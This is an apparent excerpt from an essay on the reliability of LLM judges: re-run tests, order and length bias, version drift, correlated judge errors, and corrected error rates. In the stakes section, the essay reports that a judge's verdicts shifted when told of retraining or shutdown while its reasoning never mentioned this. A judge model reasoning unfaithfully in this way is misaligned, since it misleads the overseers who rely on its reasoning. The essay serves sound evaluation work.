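Cross-examination also differs in purpose from arguing with an LLM judge. A lawyer questions a witness in front of a jury, which decides how much weight to give a retraction. Jurors may conclude that a frightened child gave in to a bully, and believe the child's first account. When an LLM judge reconsiders its own verdict, nobody else weighs the concession, and the new verdict replaces the old one. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping the original verdict in force until a fresh judge or a human reviewer has read the arguments on both sides. The evaluator can also discard the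 session in which the developer pressured the judge, whereas a witness who changes her story under questioning may later remember the changed version.

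## What re-running the judge on altered inputs reveals

A developer who doubts an LLM judge's verdict can, instead of arguing with it, run the judge again in a new session with one feature of the input changed and see whether the verdict changes. Nobody can do this with a human witness, because she remembers what she has already said. Human graders also remember their earlier choices. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore had to give each order to a different person when they measured how consistently people chose between two answers whose order changed.

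Developers can run six tests of this kind on an LLM judge:

| Test | What changes | What should happen | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical repetition | Nothing | The verdict stays the same | The verdict depended partly on chance |
| Swapped order | Which of two answers comes first | The same answer wins | Order influenced the preference |
| Reworded prompt | The phrasing of the instructions, but not their meaning | The verdict stays the same | The verdict depended on the evaluator's choice of words |
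| Padded answer | The answer's length, but not its content | The verdict stays the same, unless the rubric covers length | Length influenced the verdict |
| Changed stakes | What the prompt says the verdict will lead to | The verdict stays the same | Text unrelated to the answer influenced the verdict |
| Changed reference | The answer that the prompt treats as correct | The verdict follows the new reference | The judge did not grade by the reference it was given |

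### Identical repetition

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the most common one. The instability was concentrated in a minority of questions. For each model, the median rate was 6% or less, but the rate exceeded 20% on 28% of the questions. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so these figures partly reflect the effect of order.

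A majority vote over several runs is more stable than a single verdict. In Yagubyan's data, the vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-run majority. On the 15 least stable questions, 15 runs were enough for a 90% chance, but even 50 were not enough for 95%.

Simple arithmetic explains why close calls cost so much. Suppose a judge choosing between two verdicts returns the more common one with probability *p*. For *p* near one half, the number of runs needed for the majority to match it 95% of the time is roughly

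*K* ≈ 2.7 × *p*(1 − *p*) / (*p* − ½)²

At *p* = 0.9, three runs are enough, but *p* = 0.6 takes about 65 and *p* = 0.55 takes about 270. An evaluator would do better to report a 55–45 split as a close call than to run the judge 270 times to settle it.

Evaluators often set the temperature to zero to remove this randomness, but some remains. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on Google's cloud platform, with the temperature at zero and the model version and answer order fixed. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of verdicts, compared with 0.13% for two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10% of its verdicts, depending on the benchmark. A likely cause is that cloud servers process requests in batches, which can slightly alter the arithmetic, but Ayyagari did not test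 this.

These changes mostly cancel out in an average. Suppose two runs of a pass-or-fail judge disagree on 5% of items. If an item passes with probability *p*, the chance of disagreement on that item is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so *p*(1 − *p*) averages 0.025 across items. Random variation then gives a 500-item score a standard deviation of √(0.025/500), or about 0.7 percentage points. This test would add little to a developer's challenge to an 82% score, but it might show a developer contesting a single fail that the judge passes the same answer nearly half the time. Rankings can be less stable than average scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the same top three and top five models in all ten runs, but the Sonnet judges changed one of those groups in roughly half of the comparisons between runs.

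Repetition also provides the baseline for every other test. Suppose a judge passes an answer in 12 of 20 runs and a padded version of it in 16 of 20. The difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of about 14, so chance could easily explain it. A developer who tries dozens of alterations once each will find some that change the verdict even if none of them matters.

### Swapped order

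Feng and colleagues built a test suite called Sage, in which a judge compares six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers for the easy version, and one model wrote all six for the hard version. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones. The paper's summary describes both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 as inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the figure for GPT-5-Chat in its detailed results is 43.6%. Some of the inconsistency is run-to-run variation, because the judges ran at their default temperatures.

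People were inconsistent on 33% of the hard pairs. That figure includes disagreement between two people as well as any effect of order, so it does not show that Gemini is more consistent than an individual human grader.

Sage also provides a minimum count of a judge's errors without needing the right answers. If the answers have a true ranking, a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must be wrong at least once. Sage compares six answers per question in pairs and shows each pair in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts. On the hard set, producing a coherent ranking would require changing an average of at least 4.1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30 verdicts and 6.7 of GPT-5-Chat's. Nearly all of these changes come from pairs whose verdicts changed with the order, which account for about 3.75 of Gemini's 4.1.

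A judge's verdict can flip when the order is swapped because the judge consistently favours one position or because it is undecided. *BayesJudge* (2026) distinguishes these causes for judges comparing summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 order-sensitive comparisons and chose whichever summary came second in 87% of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142, and its choices were split more evenly between the two positions. Haiku was the most repeatable judge in Ayyagari's experiment, which used a different task, so a developer who only re-ran it on unchanged inputs could mistake it for a very dependable judge.

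The size of the effect depends heavily on the material. In *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the first answer's share of wins in a standard set of comparisons differed from 50% by 12.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 4.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found a bias of at most 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1, in five judges that included Gemini 2.5 Flash. But each of its pairs consisted of two identical answers, which a judge can easily declare a tie. A developer should therefore run the order test on the actual pairs in dispute.

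If one answer is better and swapping the order reverses the judge's preference, one of the two verdicts must be right. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that on such pairs the judge's accuracies in the two orders add up to one, so the flip alone gives no reason to trust either verdict. The usual remedy is to run both orders and record a tie when they disagree. This doubles the cost, and in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* even a fairly strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order changed.

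Grading one answer at a time is still subject to order effects, because the rubric has an order too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings produced with a fixed rubric order and with balanced orders. The top-ranked answer differed in 21–38% of cases even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge tested.

### Reworded instructions

Many choices in writing a grading prompt should not affect the verdict. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and ran both versions 20 times on ten questions with two judges. The majority verdict changed for 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. The answers were close in quality, so some of those changes could be due to chance.

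Wording can also make a judge stricter on every item. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared prompts for a judge that decides whether replies are harmful. Prompts that introduced the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" produced different safety results from prompts that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator", though the instructions meant the same thing. The study had no correct labels, so its results don't show which prompt was better.

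If a model fails under one wording and passes under four equally reasonable ones, its developer has a strong argument that the published score reflects the evaluator's choice of wording. An evaluator can prevent this objection by averaging over several wordings chosen before seeing any results.

Passing this test may mean little, because a judge that always chooses answer A will give the same verdict whatever the wording. Soumik cites *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of rewordings in which eight of nine judges tended to choose answer A regardless of content.

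### Padded answers

Soumik had a model expand 50 answers to nearly three times their length without adding substance, then asked five judges to compare the versions. Each judge's score is the share of its verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so an unbiased judge would score zero.

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
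| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

As a control, Soumik cut 25 answers short, so that the longer version really was better. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. This shows that Claude Sonnet 4, which penalized padding, still rewarded completeness. The result reveals less about Llama, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would pass too.

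Norman and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about length. They correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict and found almost no relationship for any of 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the small sample, Soumik's result is better evidence on whether length itself affects a verdict, because padding an answer changes its length but not its substance. Ordinary long and short answers also differ in quality, which can hide a length bias in a correlation.

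Formatting mattered more than length. When given the same content as plain prose and with headings and bullet points, four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73–97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time. A developer whose model writes plain paragraphs could therefore learn more by reformatting the model's failed answers than by padding them.

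### Changed stakes

An evaluator can run an LLM judge with and without any mention of the consequences, then compare the results to see whether the mention influenced the judge. This can't be done with a human witness, who usually knows what her testimony may lead to and can't be made to forget it. American courts generally try to limit the same influence on jurors by telling them not to consider the punishment when they decide on guilt.

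Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three open models judge each of 1,520 responses, ranging from safe to plainly harmful, under four different prompts. One prompt mentioned no consequences. The others added that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to release to millions of users. The largest change on the main safety benchmark, HarmBench, was in DeepSeek-R1's verdicts on subtly harmful responses. It rated 33.1% of them unsafe when the prompt mentioned no consequences and 23.3% when it mentioned release to millions, although one might have expected the mention of release to make it stricter.

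The overall effect is smaller and less regular than the paper suggests. Its summary gives average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points towards leniency across two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard. Its detailed tables average 2.7 points on HarmBench but only 0.5 on WildGuard. The paper also counts 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, including those with no change. In the tables, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 moved towards strictness and 10 did not change, so the same method gives 56.

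The experiment also lacked a control that added irrelevant text, so the shifts may be a reaction to any extra text and not to the stakes. *Who Drifted* (2026) makes the related point that in long-running evaluations, a silent change to a judge's prompt can look like a change in the system under test.

Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for references to the stakes and found none in 4,560 judgements. If the search worked, the reasoning omitted an influence on the judgements, as in the earlier experiments with source labels. But the search terms included "consequence" and "production", which should appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful text, so finding none suggests that the search may have missed something. Re-running the judge with the stakes removed from its input would reveal their effect regardless of what its reasoning contained.

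### Changed reference answers

Some changes to the input should change the verdict. For example, if the evaluator tells the judge to grade by a supplied reference answer, replacing that reference should reverse the verdicts on answers that matched the old one.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges by replacing the reference with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and writing candidate answers to match each version. On science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of cases correctly with the original references and 49.8% with randomly chosen replacements. It often marked answers wrong even though they matched the reference it was given. The problem nearly disappeared when the replacement was an answer the judge itself treated as correct, so the judges were evidently relying on their own knowledge.

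Lee and colleagues describe this as a basic limitation that larger models do not overcome, but newer models did better in their own tests. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets. A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering lost 14 points on the science questions, compared with 49 for the ordinary version.

Reversing the rubric is a similar test. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 medical conversations and left the answers unchanged. Every verdict should have changed, but only 17% changed for answers written by Gemma and 32% for answers written by LLaMA.

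When a judge fails this test, a developer can't conclude that its verdict was wrong. If the evaluator's reference is out of date, a judge that ignores it may correctly pass an answer that a judge following it would fail. The test can show that the evaluator did not measure agreement with the reference, as it reported, but someone still has to check the reference itself.

### When the provider has updated the model

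All these tests assume that the developer is running the model that produced the disputed verdict, but *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) explains why that may not be true. A program can request a model by a general name, such as "gpt-4o", or by a dated version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". The provider may change which model the general name refers to, along with hidden instructions and safety filters, without telling anyone. Probing the new version is then like cross-examining a surrogate witness instead of the original declarant. Even if the new version passes the answer, the original failing verdict may have been correct.

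If a score moves after the judge changes, the new judge may be more accurate, have a different bias, or do better only on certain kinds of item. *When the Judge Changes* calls this "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". The study compared four sizes of the Qwen3 model and four successive MiniMax releases on four datasets. Of 18 upgrades from one model to the next, only two produced a statistically reliable gain in accuracy, both involving the smallest Qwen3 model. Even when accuracy stays the same, the new judge may be right about different items, so a developer's result can still change.

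Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three kinds of change. They write a judge's score for an item *x* as

*s*(*x*) = *g*(*w* · *z*(*x*) + *b*)

where *z*(*x*) stands for the judge's assessments on separate criteria, *w* for the weight on each, *b* for an overall level of leniency and *g* for the step that turns the total into a score. If only *b* changes, every item moves in the same direction and the evaluator can adjust for it. If *w* changes, some items trade places, and the evaluator has to grade them again. If *g* becomes flat, different items get the same score, and no adjustment can recover the lost information.

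The most striking case was a minor update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2. When the judges scored research proposals, the new version gave 93% of them the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. It still wrote a rationale specific to each proposal, so a developer reading only the rationales would not have noticed the change. The update from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mainly made the judge more lenient, though 37% of its top selections also changed. Some of that turnover would have occurred without an update, because the judges ran at a temperature above zero.

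An evaluator can detect such changes with anchor items, a fixed set that the judge grades again whenever it might have changed. Because the items stay the same, a shift in their scores beyond ordinary noise must come from the judge or its set-up. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls are enough to identify the kind of change. Anchors can reveal that the judge has changed, but not how the old version would have responded to a new probe.

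### What version pinning and stored outputs can fix

Version pinning means using only one exact model version. It prevents silent updates, but Ayyagari's results show that a pinned judge can still give contradictory judgments. Pinning also preserves any bias the model has, and the provider can withdraw the pinned version. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one disappeared from the platform during the study. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing an open-weight model and keeping its own copy, as Zhang and Yang did, though this may mean using a weaker judge.

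A developer can use a judge's stored replies to check whether the judge failed an answer or a script recorded a missing verdict as a fail. In one of Ayyagari's pilot runs, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies contained no readable verdict, mostly because they hit the length limit first. But the developer cannot tell from a stored reply what the judge would have done if the answers had come in the other order.

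The evaluator can partly solve this by running the obvious tests while the model is still available and storing those results too. If it knows a version will soon disappear, it could also invite developers to submit their probes first, much as an earlier opportunity to cross-examine satisfies *Crawford* when a witness is unavailable at trial.

### Why adding judges helps less than it seems

Different models often make the same mistakes, which weakens Roth's suggestion of corroboration by another machine. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

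Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise that total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly calculates that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed.

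Running one model several times is usually worse. *When the Judge Changes* estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated Qwen3 judges on one dataset. With the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. A single vote was right less than half the time, so adding votes would not have made that judge reliable even if they had been independent. The MiniMax judges were more accurate, but their errors across repeated runs still had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71.

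Feng and colleagues found that panels of three different models were 2–15% less inconsistent than their best members. But more consistent panels are not necessarily more accurate. Kohli's panel scored 72.0% on the main dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and did clearly worse on another, with 77.7% against 84.2%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no reliable gain over the best single judge on any of seven sets of items. An evaluator that does not know which judge is best may still prefer a panel to a judge picked at random, but it should not tell a developer that nine agreeing judges amount to nine independent opinions.

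### Consistent mistakes

Inconsistency is a fairly good warning sign of error. Among the 13 models Feng and colleagues tested, the less consistent ones tended to make more errors on two benchmarks with known answers. But a consistent judge can still be wrong. In a study of 21 judges by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B scored above 0.95 for repeatability but had the strongest order bias.

Swapping the order would expose that bias, but changing irrelevant features would not expose a factual error. Suppose a judge's training has led it to treat two medicines as safe together when they are not. It may pass a dangerous answer on every run, however the answer is worded or padded, and a panel of models trained on similar text may pass it too. In the extreme case, a judge that always picked the worse of two answers would still rank answers with perfect consistency. To find the error, someone would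 have to compare the judge's verdicts with answers established in some other way.

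## What measured error rates settle in a disputed score

To find an LLM judge's consistent mistakes, an evaluator compares its verdicts with reference labels, which human experts usually set. When the judge has two possible verdicts, such as flagging a response as a safety violation or passing it, the comparison gives two rates. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe responses that it passes. Low specificity harms developers, whose safe responses are flagged, while low sensitivity harms people who rely on the audit and don't hear about the violations it missed.

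### A corrected violation rate

In an invented audit, an LLM judge reads 1,000 responses from a developer's model and flags 60 as violations. The audit's limit is 5%, so the model fails at 6%. The developer says many of the flags are false. In earlier tests against human labels, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97.

Let θ be the true violation rate, *p* the share of responses flagged, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity. The flags consist of real violations that the judge caught and safe responses that it flagged by mistake:

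*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect tests such as disease screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. In the invented audit, the corrected rate is (0.06 − 0.03) / 0.87, or 3.4%, which is under the limit. The expected counts are:

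| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 31 | 3 | 34 |
| Safe responses | 29 | 937 | 966 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The judge passes 97% of safe responses, but there are so many of them that about 29 of its 60 flags are false. With these error rates, the raw flag rate is too high whenever the true rate is below 23%. Audits often look for rare faults, so an evaluator that reports raw flag rates will tend to be too harsh on developers.

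### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Suppose the evaluator estimated specificity from 200 safe items, of which the judge flagged six. A different 200 could easily have produced two or ten false flags. The usual 95% confidence interval for the specificity runs from about 94.6% to 99.4%, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 6%. That range includes the 5% limit, so the audit can't establish whether the true rate is above or below it.

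Specificity is only one source of uncertainty. If *n* is the number of responses audited, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of safe items and violations used to test the judge, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

If sensitivity was measured on 100 known violations, the specificity estimate accounts for about 70% of this variance, the size of the audit for 29%, and the sensitivity estimate for less than 1%. The adjusted confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from 0% to about 6.4%.

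The evaluator should therefore test the judge on more safe items, but that alone would not be enough. Even if the evaluator knew both error rates exactly, auditing only 1,000 responses would leave a range of about 1.8% to 5.1% for the model's general violation rate. Auditing 2,000 responses and testing the judge on 2,000 safe items would bring the upper end down to about 4.9%, just inside the limit.

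Small test sets are also a problem in real studies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (its sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (its specificity), close to the figures in the invented audit. The researchers used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs, so the correction for false matches depended on three mistakes. To allow for this, they recalculated each result 10,000 times with randomly varied error rates and published the resulting ranges.

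### Error rates measured on another model's answers

The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the disputed model's answers as it did in testing. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this assumption can fail badly. The paper measures a judge's quality with Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores 0. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 on answers from another, Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions, the two scores were much closer, at 0.52 and 0.40.

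The correction divides by *J*, so a low *J* magnifies the effect of any mistake in the error rates. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying the same error rates to both models made the better one look worse, with a confidence interval that appeared to rule out the correct ranking.

This gives developers a specific objection. If the evaluator in the invented audit measured specificity on other companies' models, and the true specificity for this developer's model, whose responses have an unusual style, is 0.95, the corrected rate falls from 3.4% to 1.2%. If it is 0.98, the rate rises to 4.5%. The evaluator can answer the objection only by having people label some of this model's responses.

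How often a judge errs also depends on the kind of text it grades. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) had LLM judges check humanitarian situation reports. One judge's chance-corrected agreement with human labels was 0.76 on reports written by professionals but 0.47 on machine-written ones.

### When only the developer appeals

Suppose the developer in the invented audit appeals all 60 flags to human reviewers who make no mistakes. The reviewers overturn the 29 false flags and uphold 31. Nobody appeals the three missed violations, because the developer has no reason to and the evaluator does not know about them. The final score is 3.1%, which is more favorable to the developer than the true 3.4%.

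The difference is small here because the judge's sensitivity is high. In general, perfect one-sided appeals turn a true rate of θ into a reported rate of θ × *q*₁. With a sensitivity of 0.90, a model that breaks the rule 5.4% of the time scores just under 4.9% and passes. With a sensitivity of 0.60, a model could have a true rate of 8% and still pass. Before the appeals, false flags more than made up for the missed violations, but the appeals remove the false flags and leave the missed violations uncorrected.

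As with re-running the judge, the remedy is to include a random sample of passes. Suppose the reviewers grade 200 of the 940 passes without knowing the judge's verdicts. Each violation they find represents about 4.7 among the 940. If they find none, they can be 95% confident that the judge missed no more than 12. With the 31 upheld flags, that makes at most 43 violations in 1,000 responses, which is below the limit. If they find one, the upper bound on the total rises to about 51, and they need to check more passes. If the judge missed three violations, the reviewers have a roughly even chance of finding none of them.

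This takes 260 human gradings and may settle, for these 1,000 responses, what the earlier test on 200 safe items could not. The model's behavior on other responses would still be uncertain.

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, measured how much one-sided re-marking can change a ranking. Twelve models answered 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. A program first compared their answers with the reference text, and an LLM judge then reviewed the program's marks on three of the four question types. When the judge could overturn the program's rejections but not its acceptances, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B rose from last place to a tie for first. When the judge could overturn both, the same model tied for seventh.

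Many of the rescues were probably deserved, because the program could reject a correct answer for its format. But the judge was a small model, and people did not always agree with it. Pall reviewed 14 of the DeepSeek model's answers on which this judge and a second one disagreed. The main judge had accepted ten of them, and Pall rejected seven of those ten. These were the most doubtful cases, so Pall might have rejected a much smaller share of the other rescued answers.

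### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Instead of sensitivity and specificity, evaluators often report a single figure, usually raw agreement, which is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the reference label. In the invented audit, the judge agrees with the truth on 968 of 1,000 responses, or 96.8%. A useless judge that passed every response would agree on 96.6%.

Cohen's kappa allows for agreement that would occur by chance:

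κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the judge assigned the same number of each verdict at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the audit, *p*ₑ is 0.06 × 0.034 + 0.94 × 0.966, or about 0.91, so kappa is (0.968 − 0.91) / 0.09, or about 0.64, compared with 0 for the judge that passes everything.

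One task in Pall's benchmark shows how much an uneven mix of labels can inflate a score. The models decide whether two passages contradict each other, and the right answer is "no" for 53 of the 62 items. Always answering "no" would score 85.5%, higher than two of the twelve models scored.

Raw agreement is less misleading when the labels are evenly split. *CheckerBench* (2026), a study of AI agents that write programs to find faults in code, compared Claude Opus 5's verdicts with human labels on 600 items. The judge gave a positive verdict on 334 items and the human majority on 332, so the agreement expected by chance was 0.506. Raw agreement was 0.927, and kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.852.

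### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In June 2026, Norman and colleagues reported on about 541,000 verdicts by 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks. MT-Bench records which of two answers people preferred, JudgeBench mostly has objectively correct answers, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa, the highest of any judge, was only 0.51. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

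Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but that cannot explain most of the gap on MT-Bench. They put chance agreement there at about one third, because the possible verdicts are A, B and a tie. Raw agreement of 84.9% would then give a kappa of about 0.77. Chance agreement would have to be 69% to bring kappa down to 0.51. The rest of the gap probably arises because they left pairs that people had called ties out of the raw agreement figure but apparently kept them for kappa. If so, the judges were poor at recognising ties, which is a real weakness but a different one from lucky guessing.

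The choice of benchmark also changed which judges looked good. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.4 scored almost the same on MT-Bench (0.45 and 0.46) but very differently on JudgeBench (0.31 and 0.61). An evaluator that chose a judge using MT-Bench alone might therefore pick one that is bad at spotting errors.

Among the highly repeatable judges, Qwen 3 8B had the strongest order bias. It scored 0.992 for repeatability, but the first answer's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from 50%.

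Norman and colleagues propose a minimum validation protocol with five steps:

- Report kappa, or a similar measure that allows for chance, and treat it as the main result ahead of raw agreement.
- Run every comparison in both orders and report the position bias.
- Repeat the evaluation at least three times at temperature zero, without reusing stored replies.
- Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
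- If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These steps would catch a judge like Qwen 3 8B, but they would not settle the invented audit, because none of them requires the evaluator to test the judge with its own rubric on responses like the disputed ones, or to report sensitivity and specificity separately. The study is also a limited guide to current judges, because it ran in March and April 2026 and suppressed the reasoning of models that normally reason before answering, which may have made them worse judges.

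### When violations are rare

Kappa can be very low when nearly all the labels are the same, even if raw agreement is high. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found this when three experts labelled features that appeared in as few as 5% or as many as 99% of responses. The experts agreed on 97–99% of those labels, but the imbalance sharply lowered kappa. The study therefore relied mainly on Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to how common a label is. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) left kappa out of its main results for the same reason.

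A low kappa can still be accurate. Suppose two people review the same 100 responses and each flags one, but not the same one. They agree on 98% of the responses, yet their kappa is just below zero, which fairly reflects their failure to agree on any violation.

AC1 can be too generous in such cases. In the invented audit, AC1 is 0.96 and kappa is 0.64 for a judge that is wrong about nearly half of its flags. An evaluator that chooses between these measures after seeing the results can make the same judge look excellent or mediocre. Publishing the four counts (real and false flags, correct and mistaken passes) would be better, because anyone can calculate all of these figures from them.

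### Separating strictness from favouritism

Sensitivity and specificity suit two-way verdicts. For scores from 1 to 10, the UK AI Security Institute has a statistical framework that estimates several sources of a score at once. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat each score as the result of a hidden quantity φ. Putting together the terms from their examples gives

φ = baseline + grader + model + item + (grader × model) + (grader × item)

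Cut-off points along φ determine whether the score is, say, a 6 or a 7. The method estimates each term from the data and gives a range of uncertainty for each estimate. To compare the LLM judge with people, it needs both to grade some of the same answers.

| Term | What it measures | What it means in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Whether a grader is strict or lenient overall | May push a model below a fixed pass mark, but should not change its rank |
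| Model | How well a model scores across graders | The result the evaluation is trying to find |
| Item | How hard a question is | Matters if models answered different questions |
| Grader × model | Whether a grader favours or penalises one model | Can change the ranking |
| Grader × item | Whether a grader differs from others on one question | Suggests which answers to re-mark |

In one of the paper's examples, graders disagreed mostly because they used the scale differently, which an evaluator could adjust for. A standard measure of agreement was below zero, which would normally suggest that the scores were worthless. By the model's estimates, however, people consistently gave higher marks than the LLM graders, and agreement was much higher once each grader's usual strictness was subtracted.

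Like the paper's other examples, this one uses simulated data, so it demonstrates the method but gives no evidence about how biased real judges are. UK AISI emphasises the practical benefit that an evaluator can check its grader and compare models in the same analysis. But the analysis cannot determine who is right when people and the LLM judge differ. If the human graders dislike one model's style, their dislike may appear in the results as the judge's bias in that model's favour.

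### The Polish appeal-chamber exam

In the written part of the Polish exam on public-contract disputes, candidates write a full judgment in a case. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* compares the marks the official committee gave three AI-written judgments with the marks GPT-4o gave them. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

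| Model that wrote the answer | Committee's total | LLM judge's total | Committee's mark for legal provisions (out of 30) | LLM judge's mark for legal provisions (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The LLM judge was lenient, but it also barely distinguished between an answer the committee considered a poor attempt and one it considered unintelligible. The evaluator therefore could not have corrected the scores by subtracting a fixed number of marks. Subtracting the average gap of about 63 marks would give the three answers 25, 27 and 22. All would fail, as they should, but the weakest would be only a few marks behind the others, and Claude's would still be ahead of GPT-4.1's.

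Three answers are far too few to estimate an error rate. The committee may also have marked more harshly because it knew that AI systems had written the answers, which the law prevented the researchers from disguising. But this is unlikely to explain the marks on legal provisions. Claude's answer cited articles that do not exist, which anyone can check, and the LLM judge still gave it 28 out of 30.

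### When the reference labels are wrong

Every error rate so far depends on the reference labels. In the invented audit, the judge flagged six of 200 items that people had labelled safe. Suppose three of those six were violations that the labellers had missed. The judge would then have made three mistakes on 197 safe items, for a specificity of 98.5%. The corrected violation rate would rise from 3.4% to about 5.1%, which is enough to make the model fail.

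Experts also disagree about what the label should be. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four LLM judges with clinicians on 50 responses to medical questions. The strictest clinician rated 52% of the responses appropriate, and all four judges had approval rates 14 to 32 percentage points higher. Only three of the judges were clearly more lenient than the clinicians' consensus, and the evidence of leniency was weaker still when the judges were compared with the most lenient clinician. In *CheckerBench*, the three human labellers disagreed with one another on 57 of the 600 items, and the judge differed from their majority on 44. Some of the judge's apparent errors may therefore be items on which competent people disagree.

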